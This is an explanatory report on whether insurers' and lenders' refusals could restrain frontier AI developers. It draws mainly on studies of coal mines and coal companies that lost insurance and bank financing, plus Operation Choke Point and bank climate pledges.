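# Refusal of insurance and credit as pressure on frontier AI developers

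## What insurers and lenders provide, and what happens when they refuse

An insurer collects a regular payment, the premium, and in return pays for certain losses, such as the damages a court awards to someone the company has injured. A lender supplies money that the company repays with interest. When a shareholder sells, someone else buys the shares and the company keeps the same money, but a company that nobody will insure or lend to may have to stop work. Many insurers and banks have already published rules against serving coal companies, known as exit policies, and since 2025 insurers have been excluding AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. Could refusals of this kind restrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

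People want outside pressure on these companies because they doubt that the companies will take enough care on their own. Trout (2025) gives the economic reasons in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Competition for market share pulls spending away from safety. A developer that funds safety research pays the whole cost upfront, while its rivals share the benefit. A disaster at one firm would damage the reputation of all of them, so no single firm has enough reason to prevent it. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the answer, though the research was funded from elsewhere. Some harms have already reached the courts. *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026), a briefing from Tufts University's Fletcher School, reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to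 pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and that the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI.

Campaigners against an industry have often begun by pressing its shareholders to sell. The economists Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, doubt that this achieves much. They explain in a 2025 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that selling shares can affect a company's conduct only indirectly, in two ways. The new owners might press harder for reform than the old ones did, which is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared. Or the sale might lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital. When the economists fitted their model to current data, this second effect was too small to change what companies invest in. They advise investors who want change to buy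 shares and use their votes.

In an earlier Oxford report, *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) also judged the direct effect small, but thought that stigma could do far more damage. They compared the fossil fuel campaign with those against tobacco, apartheid, armaments, gambling and pornography, and AlterNet (2013) reported Caldecott as saying that every campaign they reviewed had helped to win restrictive laws. That record may partly reflect the choice of targets, since campaigners tend to pick industries that legislators already dislike.

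Refusing insurance is a more direct form of pressure. The law requires US coal mines to carry insurance. Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner (2026) found in *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* that mines became more likely to close after one of their insurers adopted a coal exit policy.

### The insurance a company buys

Most of the relevant cover is liability insurance, which pays when other people have claims against the company. The basic kind, general liability, covers bodily injury, property damage, libel, slander and the cost of defending lawsuits, among other things, according to the US Small Business Administration (SBA) in *Get business insurance*. Professional liability insurance covers errors and negligence in the services a firm provides. Technology companies buy a version called technology errors and omissions, which Trout says might pay if a developer's AI agent gave a customer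 false information, put a bug into code or made a financial transaction in breach of contract. Cyber insurance covers computer break-ins and data leaks, including the cost of notifying customers and meeting their claims, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Directors' and officers' insurance protects the people who run the company against lawsuits over how they run it.

The law requires only some of the insurance a developer carries. According to the SBA, the federal government requires every business with employees to have workers' compensation, unemployment and disability insurance, and some states require more. Customers demand much of the rest. Trout calls general liability and cyber cover practically a prerequisite for a developer that wants to sell to large businesses.

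Lenders also require insurance. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage, or get a mortgage without homeowner's insurance, so the insurer becomes a gatekeeper for the purchase. Industrial projects that need a great deal of capital are likewise unlikely to attract it without cover against costly mishaps, according to Fortune's *U.S. states may be fighting ‘woke’ capitalism* (2022), an Associated Press report on insurers leaving coal, oil and gas. When insurers refuse a project, lenders can therefore refuse it too, even if they have no objection of their own.

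Every policy limits what the insurer will pay, usually both for each claim and in total over the policy's term. Trout illustrates the per-claim limit with a technology company whose policy pays up to $5 million per claim. If one data breach leads to fifty lawsuits, the insurer still pays at most $5 million, because all fifty arise from a single error.

Capacity is the largest loss that an insurer, or all insurers together, will agree to cover for one customer or risk. Big companies combine policies from several insurers to get more capacity. Trout estimates that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars and that no company can assemble more than $20 billion of cover. Insurers increase their own capacity by buying reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes on some or all of the risk in return for a share of the premium. Most of the premium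 that American insurers pass on to reinsurers goes abroad, according to *Reinsurance*, by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). So an American insurer willing to cover an unpopular customer may be unable to offer much if foreign reinsurers refuse to share the risk.

Insurers can also refuse in part by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes one kind of loss from a policy that otherwise stays in force. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A company that accepts an AI exclusion still has a policy to show its landlord or customers, but it bears its AI losses alone.

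A company that cannot buy cover can self-insure, which means keeping the risk and setting money aside for it. It can do this formally through a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures it. About 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies have a captive, according to NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies*, and the world total has grown from roughly 1,000 in 1980 to about 8,000. A captive operates much like a commercial insurer and has to hold capital and reserves. It will not refuse to cover its parent on principle, but the money behind a captive with a single owner comes from that owner, so captives help rich companies much more than poor ones.

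### Loans, bonds and private credit

In the simplest case, one bank lends to one company. For larger sums, a few banks arrange a syndicated loan and pass pieces of it to other lenders. Revolving credit lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to an agreed limit. A bond divides a debt into securities that investors can trade. In private credit, the borrower negotiates a loan directly with a small group of nonbank lenders, and most such loans are never traded, as the New York Fed's *NBFIs in Focus* (2025) explains.

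Borrowers move between these sources, and large ones do so most easily. *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (Banegas, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares private credit with leveraged loans, which are syndicated loans that banks arrange for firms with weak credit ratings. Each market held about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Among larger borrowers, 41 percent had used both markets, compared with about 25 percent of small ones. When the leveraged loan market was tight in early 2023, about half of its previous borrowers who took out a new loan got it from private lenders. They probably paid more, since the typical margin over the benchmark interest rate was five percentage points in private credit and four in leveraged loans, although part of that gap reflects riskier borrowers. Most firms in the study have revenues below $1 billion, so the figures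 are only a rough guide to what a frontier developer could expect.

A bank that declines to lend to a company may still be financing the private credit fund that does. According to the New York Fed, the largest American banks had lent around $95 billion to private credit lenders.

Insurers also usually get the chance to refuse more often than lenders do. Liability policies commonly run for a year, after which the insurer can decline to renew, while the typical loan in the Federal Reserve study runs for five years. Once a lender has paid out the money, it can put pressure on the borrower only through the conditions in the contract until the borrower needs to refinance.

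### Why insurers and lenders refuse

Some insurers refuse cover because they cannot estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, which they must do to set a premium. According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data on past AI incidents and fear that the costs could be exceedingly high. Such refusals can become less common as insurers gather data. Cyber insurers faced the same shortage, and they offered more cover and better advice on prevention as incidents accumulated. AI may take longer because the technology changes so fast that past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

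Insurers also refuse some customers whose risk they could price but whom they consider disreputable. Carradori and colleagues explain these refusals through non-actuarial costs, meaning costs of serving a customer other than expected claims. These costs usually come from pressure by retail customers, investors or the wider public. Insurers have published rules against covering controversial weapons, tobacco and coal, and the Italian insurer Generali has one based on a firm's human rights record. An insurer with no listed shares and no household customers feels less of this pressure, and may welcome business that a better-known rival has given up.

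The third reason is that a government demands the refusal. Sanctions have led insurers to stop covering shipments of Russian and Iranian oil. Every insurer under the sanctioning government's authority has to refuse at once, whatever it thinks of the customer, so the customer must look for cover abroad.

Lenders have the same three reasons, except that they consider the chance of default instead of expected claims. In practice the reasons mix. The Associated Press report in Fortune describes insurers leaving fossil fuels partly because investors demanded it and partly because they had begun to connect mines and pipelines with the storm damage they pay for under other policies. Both reputation and claims experience were involved, and an insurer's public statement may not reveal how much each mattered. The balance determines whether better data, a change in public feeling, or a change in the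 law would bring the insurer back.

### Stigma and discipline

Stigma is disapproval that makes others unwilling to deal with a company because of what it does, whatever the financial risk. E&E News' *Coal, oil sands companies feel growing insurance squeeze* reported a case that the Australian construction group BMD described to Australia's Parliament. BMD wrote that insurers had covered its ordinary road and rail work for over forty years but could no longer do so when the client had a connection with coal. The work was no more dangerous than before. BMD had an interest in complaining, and the company behind Australia's Carmichael coal mine said it had all the insurance it needed.

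Discipline means making a company act more carefully by attaching conditions, prices or the threat of refusal to a service it needs. Logue points out that car insurers, for example, adjust premiums to a driver's history and mileage, so careless drivers pay more. Insurers could also inspect their customers and require specific precautions as a condition of cover. Logue finds that they do this surprisingly seldom, and suggests that one reason is that in most American states an insurer that inspects badly can be liable to the people who get hurt.

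Insurers can discipline customers by rewarding precautions, as when a driver who slows down gets a cheaper policy. Stigma does not reward precautions in this way, and no precaution on the building site would have helped BMD while its client mined coal. An insurer that leaves an industry for good also loses access to its customers' accident records and the chance to set terms. Staying, however, creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect.

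### When a refusal bites

Whatever the motive, a refusal bites when four conditions hold:

1. The law or a contract requires the service.
2. Few others will supply it.
3. Changing supplier is slow.
4. The company cannot pay from its own funds.

A motorist needs liability insurance because most states forbid driving without it. One insurer's refusal is at most a nuisance, though, where plenty of others sell the same policy and can issue it quickly. If all of them refused, the motorist could not drive legally. A coal mine is more vulnerable to a refusal. The law requires it to have cover, licensing and capital rules limit who can supply it, and Carradori and colleagues find that mines seldom change insurers. A policy also lapses on a fixed date, so a mine that took three months to replace it would have to shut in the meantime.

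Frontier developers differ on the fourth condition. Trout estimated in 2025 that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is many times the roughly $20 billion in coverage that the whole insurance market would sell to one customer, and a company that wealthy can treat insurance as optional. Developers that are not yet profitable have to pay legal claims from investors' money or from insurance, according to EconoFact, and some have considered setting investors' money aside for this. But even a developer with plenty of cash has to find a willing insurer if a customer's contract requires a policy from an outside insurer.

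## Records of US coal mines after insurers withdrew

Coal offers the best evidence so far on what happens to companies when insurers turn them away, because insurers have been leaving the industry since 2017 and American regulators record who insures each mine. Environmental groups began pressing insurers to adopt exit policies that year, in a campaign first called Unfriend Coal and now Insure Our Future. The campaign publishes an annual scorecard that rates up to 30 of the world's largest insurers and reinsurers from 0 to 10 on how strict their policies are.

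### How exit policies spread

The European insurers SCOR, Zurich and AXA announced coal policies in the last months of 2017, and Generali, Allianz, Swiss Re and Munich Re followed in 2018. The big American insurers announced theirs later, Chubb in 2019 and AIG and Travelers in 2022. Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022* put the number of coal exit policies at 41, up from 35 a year earlier. Insurers with such policies then held 62 percent of the reinsurance market and 39 percent of primary insurance, which customers buy directly. By September 2023 the number of policies had reached 45 (Insure Our Future, 2023).

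The number of insurers restricting coal then nearly stopped growing. *Within Our Power* (Khan 2024), the campaign's eighth scorecard, found some restriction on coal at 25 of 30 insurers, one more than the year before. Eighteen refused to cover new coal mines and power plants. Only six refused companies that were developing new coal projects, and eight planned to leave coal altogether, by 2030 in Europe and the OECD countries and by 2040 worldwide. Allianz had the highest coal score, 7.6 out of 10. Chubb and Travelers scored 1.2, and five insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, scored zero.

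Insurers can also reverse these policies easily. In 2020, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers, was only "asking" them to stop selling new cover for thermal coal, the kind that power plants burn (World Economic Forum, 2020). Its new chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, dropped the request in 2025, according to *Lloyd's loosens fossil-fuel stance as politics harden against "green" agenda* (Sellers, 2025). *Charity accuses Lloyd's agents of 'underperforming' on climate change* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported a charity's assessment that progress had stalled since 2024 and that the firms running Lloyd's insurers were doing worse across the board.

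What an insurer's coal policy restricts matters as much as whether it has one. Allianz's policy is one of the strictest. It rules out stand-alone cover for building or running thermal coal mines, in both new and renewed contracts, and it restricts companies that depend heavily on coal unless they have a credible plan to change. It exempts coal used in steelmaking. Many other policies are vaguer or apply only to new projects.

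Carradori and colleagues examined which insurers adopt coal policies. Allowing for size and profitability, unlisted insurers were 42 percentage points less likely to have one in a given year. Specialty insurers, which concentrate on business customers, were 31 points less likely. Insurers that earned an unusually large share of their premiums from fossil fuels, and so had the most business to lose, were 22 points less likely.

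### Matching insurers to mines

Insurance contracts are normally private. But a US coal mine must prove to its state regulator that it has liability insurance before it can get or renew a permit, and the regulator keeps the certificates. Carradori and colleagues requested these certificates under freedom-of-information laws. Nine of the 25 states with coal mines supplied usable records, covering 13,935 policies at 698 mines. Those mines produced 79 percent of American coal between 2014 and mid-2024. A certificate lists the mine's insurers, the kinds of cover and the dates, but not the premium.

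The researchers linked the certificates to federal Mine Safety and Health Administration data on each mine's quarterly output and whether it was still operating. They also linked them to the campaign's scorecards, which record which insurers had coal policies and how strict those policies were, and searched for the dates on which insurers announced the policies. Of the 56 insurance groups that covered the mines, 12 adopted a coal policy during the period.

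Carradori and colleagues compared different insurers of the same mine. Comparing the number of insured mines before and after a policy would have been misleading, because American coal was shrinking anyway and an insurer might drop a mine because it was about to fail. The typical mine used four insurers over the decade and had about two at any one time. If a mine has become dangerous or is running out of money, both insurers have reason to leave. If one insurer adopts a coal policy, the other never does, and only the first leaves, the mine's condition is unlikely to be the reason.

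### What insurers did after announcing a policy

After insurers adopted a coal policy, the number of mines they covered fell by 16 percent relative to insurers that did not, or 3.7 mines for the average insurer. The amount of coal produced at the mines they covered fell by 66 percent, or about 3.7 million short tons a quarter. Closures alone do not explain the fall, because among mines that operated throughout the period, the estimates imply 35 percent fewer insured mines and 53 percent less insured coal. The previous year's draft, *Insurers' Carbon Underwriting Policies* (Sautner, Carradori and von Meyerinck, 2025), used fewer mines and found the same 16 percent fall in insured mines but a 56 percent fall in insured coal.

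In the comparison within each mine, the chance that an insurer was covering the mine fell by 12.7 percentage points after that insurer adopted a coal policy, a little under a third of the starting level of 41 percent. The starting level was low because the researchers counted every insurer that ever covered a mine in every quarter for which they had certificates, including quarters when it wasn't covering the mine.

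The timing supports their reading. Before an announcement, insurers that were about to adopt a policy kept their mines as often as insurers that never adopted one. Afterwards a gap opened, reaching 8 points within two quarters, 17 points within about a year, by which time most annual insurance contracts had come up for renewal, and 23 points some months later. These figures somewhat overstate how many mines the insurers dropped, because when one insurer leaves a mine and another of the mine's insurers takes over the business, the comparison counts both the departure and the gain.

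Insurers nonetheless withdrew further than they had promised. Insure Our Future's *Insurers accelerated the shift away from coal, new study finds* notes that 13 of the 30 insurers on its scorecard had coal policies by the end of 2019, but only three of those restricted cover for existing coal production. The certificates are for mines that already had permits or were getting them, so many insurers apparently cut back on business that their own policies allowed them to keep. A policy one standard deviation stricter than average went with a further drop of about 5 percentage points in the chance that cover continued.

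Some insurers did not follow the average trend. Zurich had the second-highest coal score on the 2024 scorecard, yet it became one of the main insurers of American mines. The campaign, working from the 2025 draft, said that Zurich had taken on more than three quarters of the mines that AIG dropped in late 2019. Zurich is a leading seller of workers' compensation, which pays injured employees, and the campaign does not oppose that coverage. But the campaign doubted that these sales explained the increase, since Zurich had 4.8 percent of the workers' compensation market and insured 13.8 percent of the mines. An earlier report by Insure Our Future (2023) found that five insurers covered mines producing 41 percent of American coal in 2022, and that four of the five had coal policies. Berkshire Hathaway has no coal policy but cut its coverage considerably.

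Insurers that adopted policies dropped general liability cover but, on average, did not cut workers' compensation. SCOR and Zurich had written exceptions of this sort into their policies.

However, mines with many accidents lost cover about as often as mines with few, and neither size nor productivity made a clear difference. By the definitions used earlier, this is stigma with very little discipline, because an operator who halved the accident rate would have had no better chance of keeping a departing insurer. The insurers may have charged careful operators lower premiums, which the certificates do not record.

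### How far other insurers filled the gap

Mines that lost an insurer had few others to turn to. In 2014 only 32 insurance groups covered coal mines in the sample, and six of them, which together insured half the mines, later adopted a policy on coal. A new insurer needs a license and capital, and it also has to learn things about a mine that the mine's existing insurers already know. The average relationship between a mine and an insurer lasted three and a half years.

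To measure replacement, Carradori and colleagues called a mine exposed if, between 2014 and 2016, at least one of its insurers was a company that later adopted a coal policy. Because they fixed this label early, insurers' later decisions about which mines to drop could not affect it. After the first such policy, the average exposed mine lost 0.35 insurers with coal policies and gained 0.22 without them, so about 36 percent of the withdrawn relationships were not replaced. Insurers without policies also sold each mine a wider range of cover.

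The 36 percent is a rough figure because it rests on a net loss of about an eighth of an insurer per mine, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. The number of insurers is also an imperfect measure of cover, since a mine that gets everything it needs from one insurer is as legally secure as a mine with three. But the count does show how little choice a mine would have if its only insurer also withdrew.

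### Mines that closed

About a year after the first of its insurers adopted a policy, an exposed mine was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be on the government's list of abandoned mines than it would otherwise have been. In the average quarter, 11 percent of mines were on that list. Operators rarely reopen abandoned mines.

A group of 100 exposed mines with the sample's average number of insurers would have about 180 insurance relationships in a given quarter, half of them with insurers that have adopted or will adopt a coal policy. After insurers adopt the first policies, the mines lose about 35 of those relationships and gain about 22 others, a net loss of roughly 12. Over the same period, the number of abandoned mines rises from 11 to about 14, so the policies account for about three closures, and about 86 mines remain open.

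An increase of three mines in a hundred is small, but it raises the abandoned share by a quarter. The effect also grows with time. The researchers estimated an increase of 4.2 points over the whole period up to 2024, in which many mines lost a second or third insurer. Other calculations gave weaker results. The average increase over the quarters after insurers adopted their policies was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to the early quarters, when almost nothing happened. A calculation based on the share of each mine's insurers that had adopted policies also showed an increase in closures, but it was not statistically significant either.

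Carradori and colleagues cite filings in which CONSOL Energy, Arch Resources and other coal companies told investors that losing insurance could threaten their operations. Several members of the Lignite Energy Council, a coal trade association, had received notices that their insurers would not renew.

### Six points or twelve

The 2.8 points average over exposed mines that lost cover and exposed mines that did not, since an insurer may ignore its own policy or another insurer may step in. Carradori and colleagues also estimated the effect of losing an insurer on the mines that lost one. For this they used only the losses of cover that an insurer's policy predicts, a technique known as instrumental variables. A direct comparison of mines that had and had not lost an insurer could mislead, because a failing mine may let its insurance lapse.

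In an analysis that followed each insurer separately, losing one because of its coal policy raised a mine's chance of abandonment by about 6 percentage points. In an analysis of each mine's total number of insurers, counted after any replacements had arrived, each net loss of one insurer raised the chance by about 12 points.

The estimates differ because many mines find a new insurer. Suppose ten mines each lose their insurer and five immediately find another. If losing an insurer raises the chance of closing by 12 percentage points for mines that don't find a replacement, and has no effect on those that do, the average increase across all ten is 6 points. The larger estimate is the better guide to what refusal can do when a customer can't find another insurer, and the smaller one to what a single insurer can expect to achieve by leaving.

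Neither estimate is precise. The uncertainty range around the 12 points runs from slightly below zero to about 26, and the researchers treat both estimates as indicative because policy adoption is only a moderately strong predictor of lost cover. The method also assumes that an insurer's policy affects a mine only through insurance. Banks were adopting coal policies in the same years, and a mine with well-known international insurers may also have borrowed from well-known international banks. The controls account for any tightening of credit that affected all mines equally, but not for one that affected exposed mines more.

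### When an insurer leaves entirely and when it trims

Carradori and colleagues wrote down a model of why insurers behave this way. It extends a standard account in which an insurer weighs only premiums, expected claims and the cost of the capital it must hold. In simplified form, an insurer's profit from coal is:

profit = M − C(E) − F

M is the premiums from coal customers, minus expected claims and the cost of capital. E is the insurer's coal exposure, with more weight on kinds of cover closer to the mining itself. C(E) is the cost of public and customer pressure, which rises at an increasing rate as exposure grows. F is a fixed penalty for being caught breaking a public promise. An insurer with a coal policy incurs F if it covers any coal, and F is larger for stricter policies.

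In an invented example, an insurer earns $6 million from general liability cover for mines and $4 million from workers' compensation. Pressure over the liability business costs it $8 million, and pressure over workers' compensation costs $1 million. Dropping the liability business raises its profit from $1 million to $3 million, before the penalty F. If F is $2 million, the insurer drops liability but keeps workers' compensation, because it still makes $1 million. If F is $5 million, even the remaining business loses money, and the insurer leaves coal. Cutting back further would not help, because F stays the same until the last coal customer is gone.

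In the model, the insurer also charges more for the kinds of cover that attract the most pressure. The certificates do not show whether this happened, but Rainforest Action Network's *U.S. Insurers Fail on Climate Action* (2020), a release about that year's scorecard, reported that coal companies were facing price increases of up to 40 percent.

A mine stays open as long as its insurers together provide the legal minimum of cover. Insurers with no policy against covering coal take on some of the abandoned business, but as their exposure grows, they stand to lose more from pressure, so they stop before replacing all the lost cover.

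The researchers designed the model around the patterns in their data, so its fit does not independently prove that reputation drives insurers. The explanation is plausible, though, because the business is small. Khan put fossil fuels at under 2 percent of premiums for the average large insurer, and Carradori and colleagues found no change in insurers' total premiums after they adopted a coal policy. When an insurer has so little revenue to lose, a modest F is enough to make it leave. The same reasoning applies to any customer that brings an insurer a little revenue and a lot of criticism, but much less to a customer or industry that the insurer depends on.

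### How far the finding can be trusted

Two findings by Carradori and colleagues count against the most obvious alternative explanation, that the mines were already failing. They found no clear sign that closures were concentrated among small, unproductive or accident-prone mines, as they should have been if insurers had been avoiding bad risks. The effect was also stronger where coal prices were higher, the opposite of what one would expect if mines were closing because they had become unprofitable. The price comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured prices by state, and states differ in many other ways.

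A more serious problem is that there are few unexposed mines for comparison. The closure estimates use 317 mines, and 89 percent of the quarterly records come from exposed mines. If mines stay in the records for similar lengths of time, only around 35 had insurers that never adopted a policy. A handful of closures among those 35 for unrelated reasons would noticeably change the result. The finding that insurers with policies left more often is more reliable, because it compares each mine with itself.

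There is little evidence that mines that stayed open produced less. One estimate suggests output fell by about 24 percent, but it comes from just 67 mines, and another was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The 2025 draft reported that affected mines cut output and jobs, but the 2026 version concludes that insurance mainly determines whether a mine operates at all.

Most of these mines are also very small. Half of the quarterly records are of mines producing about 10,000 short tons or less, while the average is 400,000. Large mines in the sample were not clearly less likely to close than small ones, but neither group has much in common with a company that can raise billions of dollars from investors.

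The result also depends on the permit rule that makes mines carry general liability insurance. Fewer than 20 of the certificates mention self-insurance, so very few mines could get around the rule by insuring themselves, as most very large companies can. No such permit rule applies to frontier developers. The law does require them to have workers' compensation, but that is the one kind of insurance that insurers leaving coal kept selling.

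## Loan records of coal companies after banks withdrew

A bank's refusal matters only if the company needs money that it cannot earn itself or raise elsewhere. Coal companies usually do, because mines and power plants are expensive and take decades to pay for themselves, and banks either lend the money or arrange the bonds that raise it. In 2020 Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, called the company's banking relationships strong. By 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside funding.

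Green and Vallee (2024) quote both remarks in a draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, the main study of how coal companies fared after banks adopted exit policies. Some of the estimates changed in the final version, Green and Vallee (2025), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*.

### Whether money is easy to replace

Many economists expect exit policies to achieve little, because one lender's money is as good as another's. If lenders holding a fifth of an industry's debt leave, the others each have to hold a quarter more of it, and they will ask for a somewhat higher interest rate because more of their money depends on one industry. In this theory, the higher rate is the only harm to the borrower. Models fitted to stock markets, including the one by Berk and van Binsbergen, imply that the increase stays small unless a very large share of investors leave.

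Bank loans fit this theory less well than shares do. A bank that has lent to a mine for ten years has seen its accounts, knows its managers and has valued its equipment. A new bank has to learn all this and may wonder why the old one left, so at first it will lend less or charge more. Economists call this relationship lending, and it means that losing a bank can hurt a borrower even when plenty of others have money to lend. Large construction loans are even harder to replace, because few banks know the region and the type of project. A published exit policy should reduce the new bank's suspicion, though, by showing that the old one left for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

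### Scoring the policies

Green and Vallee found 82 banks that had published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously provided about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt, but many had given up very little. To compare the policies, the researchers wrote each one as a logical rule and applied it to 14 hypothetical requests for money, such as a loan for an existing customer to expand a mine. They measured a policy's strength as the share of these requests that the bank would refuse.

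The Japanese bank MUFG refuses to finance new coal power plants, which rules out two of the 14 requests and gives it a score of 0.14. In 2019 Barclays stopped financing new coal plants and mines and the expansion of existing ones. In 2020 it also began refusing all financing to companies that earned more than half their revenue from thermal coal, with the threshold falling to 30 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2030. Its policy will eventually rule out 13 of the 14 requests, for a score of 0.93.

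Banks' coal policies leave large gaps even after every scheduled tightening. Of the banks with a policy, 96 percent would refuse a new customer that wanted to build a coal power plant. Only 30 percent would refuse a general loan to an existing customer that earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal and wanted the money for its mining business. Many coal companies could therefore keep borrowing from banks with public policies against coal.

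Large banks and European banks had the strongest coal policies. How much a bank lent to coal made no clear difference to the strength of its policy, whereas insurers with a lot of fossil fuel business were less likely to adopt a policy. Banks did not adopt stronger policies when their coal customers were already borrowing less. If they had, the later fall in lending would have looked like an effect of the policies.

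Banks generally followed their published coal policies. Among banks with a policy, those whose policy was one standard deviation stronger cut their coal financing by a further 19 to 24 percent after 2015. The cuts also appear in comparisons of different banks' financing of the same company in the same year, so they do not simply reflect companies that had stopped asking for money.

### What happened to the borrowers

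A company that loses one bank may find another, so the researchers also had to measure each company's borrowing from all sources. They first calculated how exposed each company was to the policies:

exposure = sum, over all the company's banks, of (bank's share of the company's 2009–2013 financing × strength of the bank's policy that year)

A company that had raised 60 percent of its money from a bank whose policy now scores 0.5, and the rest from banks with no policy, has an exposure of 0.3. Each bank's share of the company's funding is measured before the policies, so a company cannot change its exposure by switching banks later. At least half of the companies had no exposure.

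The researchers studied 486 companies that together produced about 75 percent of the world's coal. They compared companies of similar size in the same country so that national energy policy would not distort the result. In the draft, a company with exposure one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20 percent less a year, with a wide margin of error of about 3 to 34 percent. Green and Vallee put the effect at about 15 percent in slides from September 2024. Small companies borrowed about 36 percent less, and companies that depended heavily on coal borrowed about 34 percent less. The fall for large companies was too small to distinguish from zero.

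Exposed companies' total assets also fell by 5 to 7 percent. These companies did not raise more money by selling shares, and the researchers found no sign that they borrowed more from banks without policies. The September slides show slightly more borrowing from nonbank lenders, but the increase is only weakly statistically significant.

The slides describe one refinancing in detail. CONSOL Energy, one of the coal companies that had warned investors about losing insurance, had a $400 million revolving credit line from 14 banks. When the line came up for renewal, nine banks, including Citibank, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, withdrew commitments of about $280 million. Four of the remaining banks increased their commitments, and five others joined, most of them small regional banks offering between $5 million and $35 million each. This replaced about half of the lost money,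 leaving CONSOL with a $260 million line. Some of the nine banks that left may have done so for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Power plants that closed

The study's most direct evidence of a physical effect comes from coal power plants. After 2015, a plant was 41 percent more likely to retire in a given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. Before 2015, when hardly any policies existed, more exposed owners retired their plants no sooner than others did. Emissions from exposed owners' plants also fell, partly because the plants that stayed open emitted less, probably because they ran for fewer hours.

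The link between lost credit and closed plants is weaker than it appears from these figures. Mining companies accounted for most of the fall in new borrowing, and the fall among power companies was too small to distinguish from zero. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies can borrow to move away from coal, which most policies allow. If so, the banks pushed these companies toward other kinds of power rather than cutting off their funding. But the long-term debt of power companies did fall, so the banks may have done some of both.

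To estimate the effect on the climate, the researchers calculated that bank policies had made the average coal plant about 20 percent more likely to retire each year, then projected how many plants would have stayed open without the policies. The draft put the avoided emissions at about one gigaton of greenhouse gases since 2015. The published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons. The draft's figure left out emissions from replacement electricity, and the researchers warned that a net figure might be half as large. The published figure covers energy production as a whole, which may explain why it is lower.

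Either amount is small compared with what climate targets require. In the draft's projection, existing policies would avoid 15 gigatons by 2050, about 12 percent of the cut in coal power emissions needed to keep warming below 2°C. If every coal plant's owner were as exposed to exit policies as the average exposed owner, that share would rise to 43 percent.

A more technical weakness is that the borrowing result depends heavily on a few banks. The Dutch bank ING accounts for 37 percent of the statistical weight, although it had provided less than 1 percent of the sample's coal financing, and ten banks account for 88 percent. Anything unusual about ING's coal customers could therefore change the estimate considerably.

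### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice, working with bank regulators, began Operation Choke Point, which pressed certain banks to cut ties with lawful but disfavored businesses, including sellers of guns, ammunition and tobacco, online gambling sites, pornographers and payday lenders. The department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors in six months and ended the operation in 2017. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used the operation to test whether companies can replace lenders that drop them.

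The department targeted only some banks, so the researchers could compare a company's dealings with targeted and untargeted banks. They identified 11 targeted banks among the 30 largest in the country. Before the operation, these banks were similar to the others in size, profit and lending to the listed trades, so the choice of banks looks close to random. The loan data came from confidential Federal Reserve records of every corporate loan above $1 million at large banks, and covered 5,670 companies from 2012 to 2016.

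The targeted banks cut the credit they promised to small and medium-sized companies (assets below $250 million) by about 10 percent. They also shortened these companies' loans by about two months and demanded collateral more often. In a normal quarter about 5 percent of companies lost a bank, and the chance of being dropped by a targeted bank rose by 4.5 percentage points. Large companies kept their credit lines, although they too were dropped more often.

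Most companies turned to other lenders. They became 74 percent more likely than usual to start borrowing from a bank that the department had not targeted. Their total credit, interest rates, profits and investment did not measurably change. Small companies with heavy debts ended up with modestly less credit, while large profitable ones arranged extra, apparently as a precaution. Smaller companies in general also had to accept shorter loans and pledge more collateral when they replaced a lender.

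The design is stronger than the coal study's because the government chose which banks to pressure and the companies had done nothing to cause that pressure. However, the government blacked out the official list of banks, so the researchers reconstructed it mainly from an expert report in a lawsuit that payday lenders brought against the regulators. If some of the banks they treated as unaffected were also under pressure, the study understates how far lenders withdrew. The researchers also left out payday lenders, the operation's main target, because few of them borrow from large banks. Loan data could also miss the harm to a company that loses its bank account or its means of taking card payments, though steady profits suggest that such harm was uncommon among the companies in the data.

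### Banks with climate commitments

Since 2024, several research groups have studied banks that made broader climate promises. The results fall between those of the two main studies, and most are closer to the results for Operation Choke Point.

Some banks did not withdraw. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) used official European loan records to follow banks that had promised to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero. These banks did not reduce the supply of credit to the sectors they had singled out, and their borrowers were no more likely to cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. Unlike the stricter coal policies, many of these promises did not name customers or loans that the bank would refuse.

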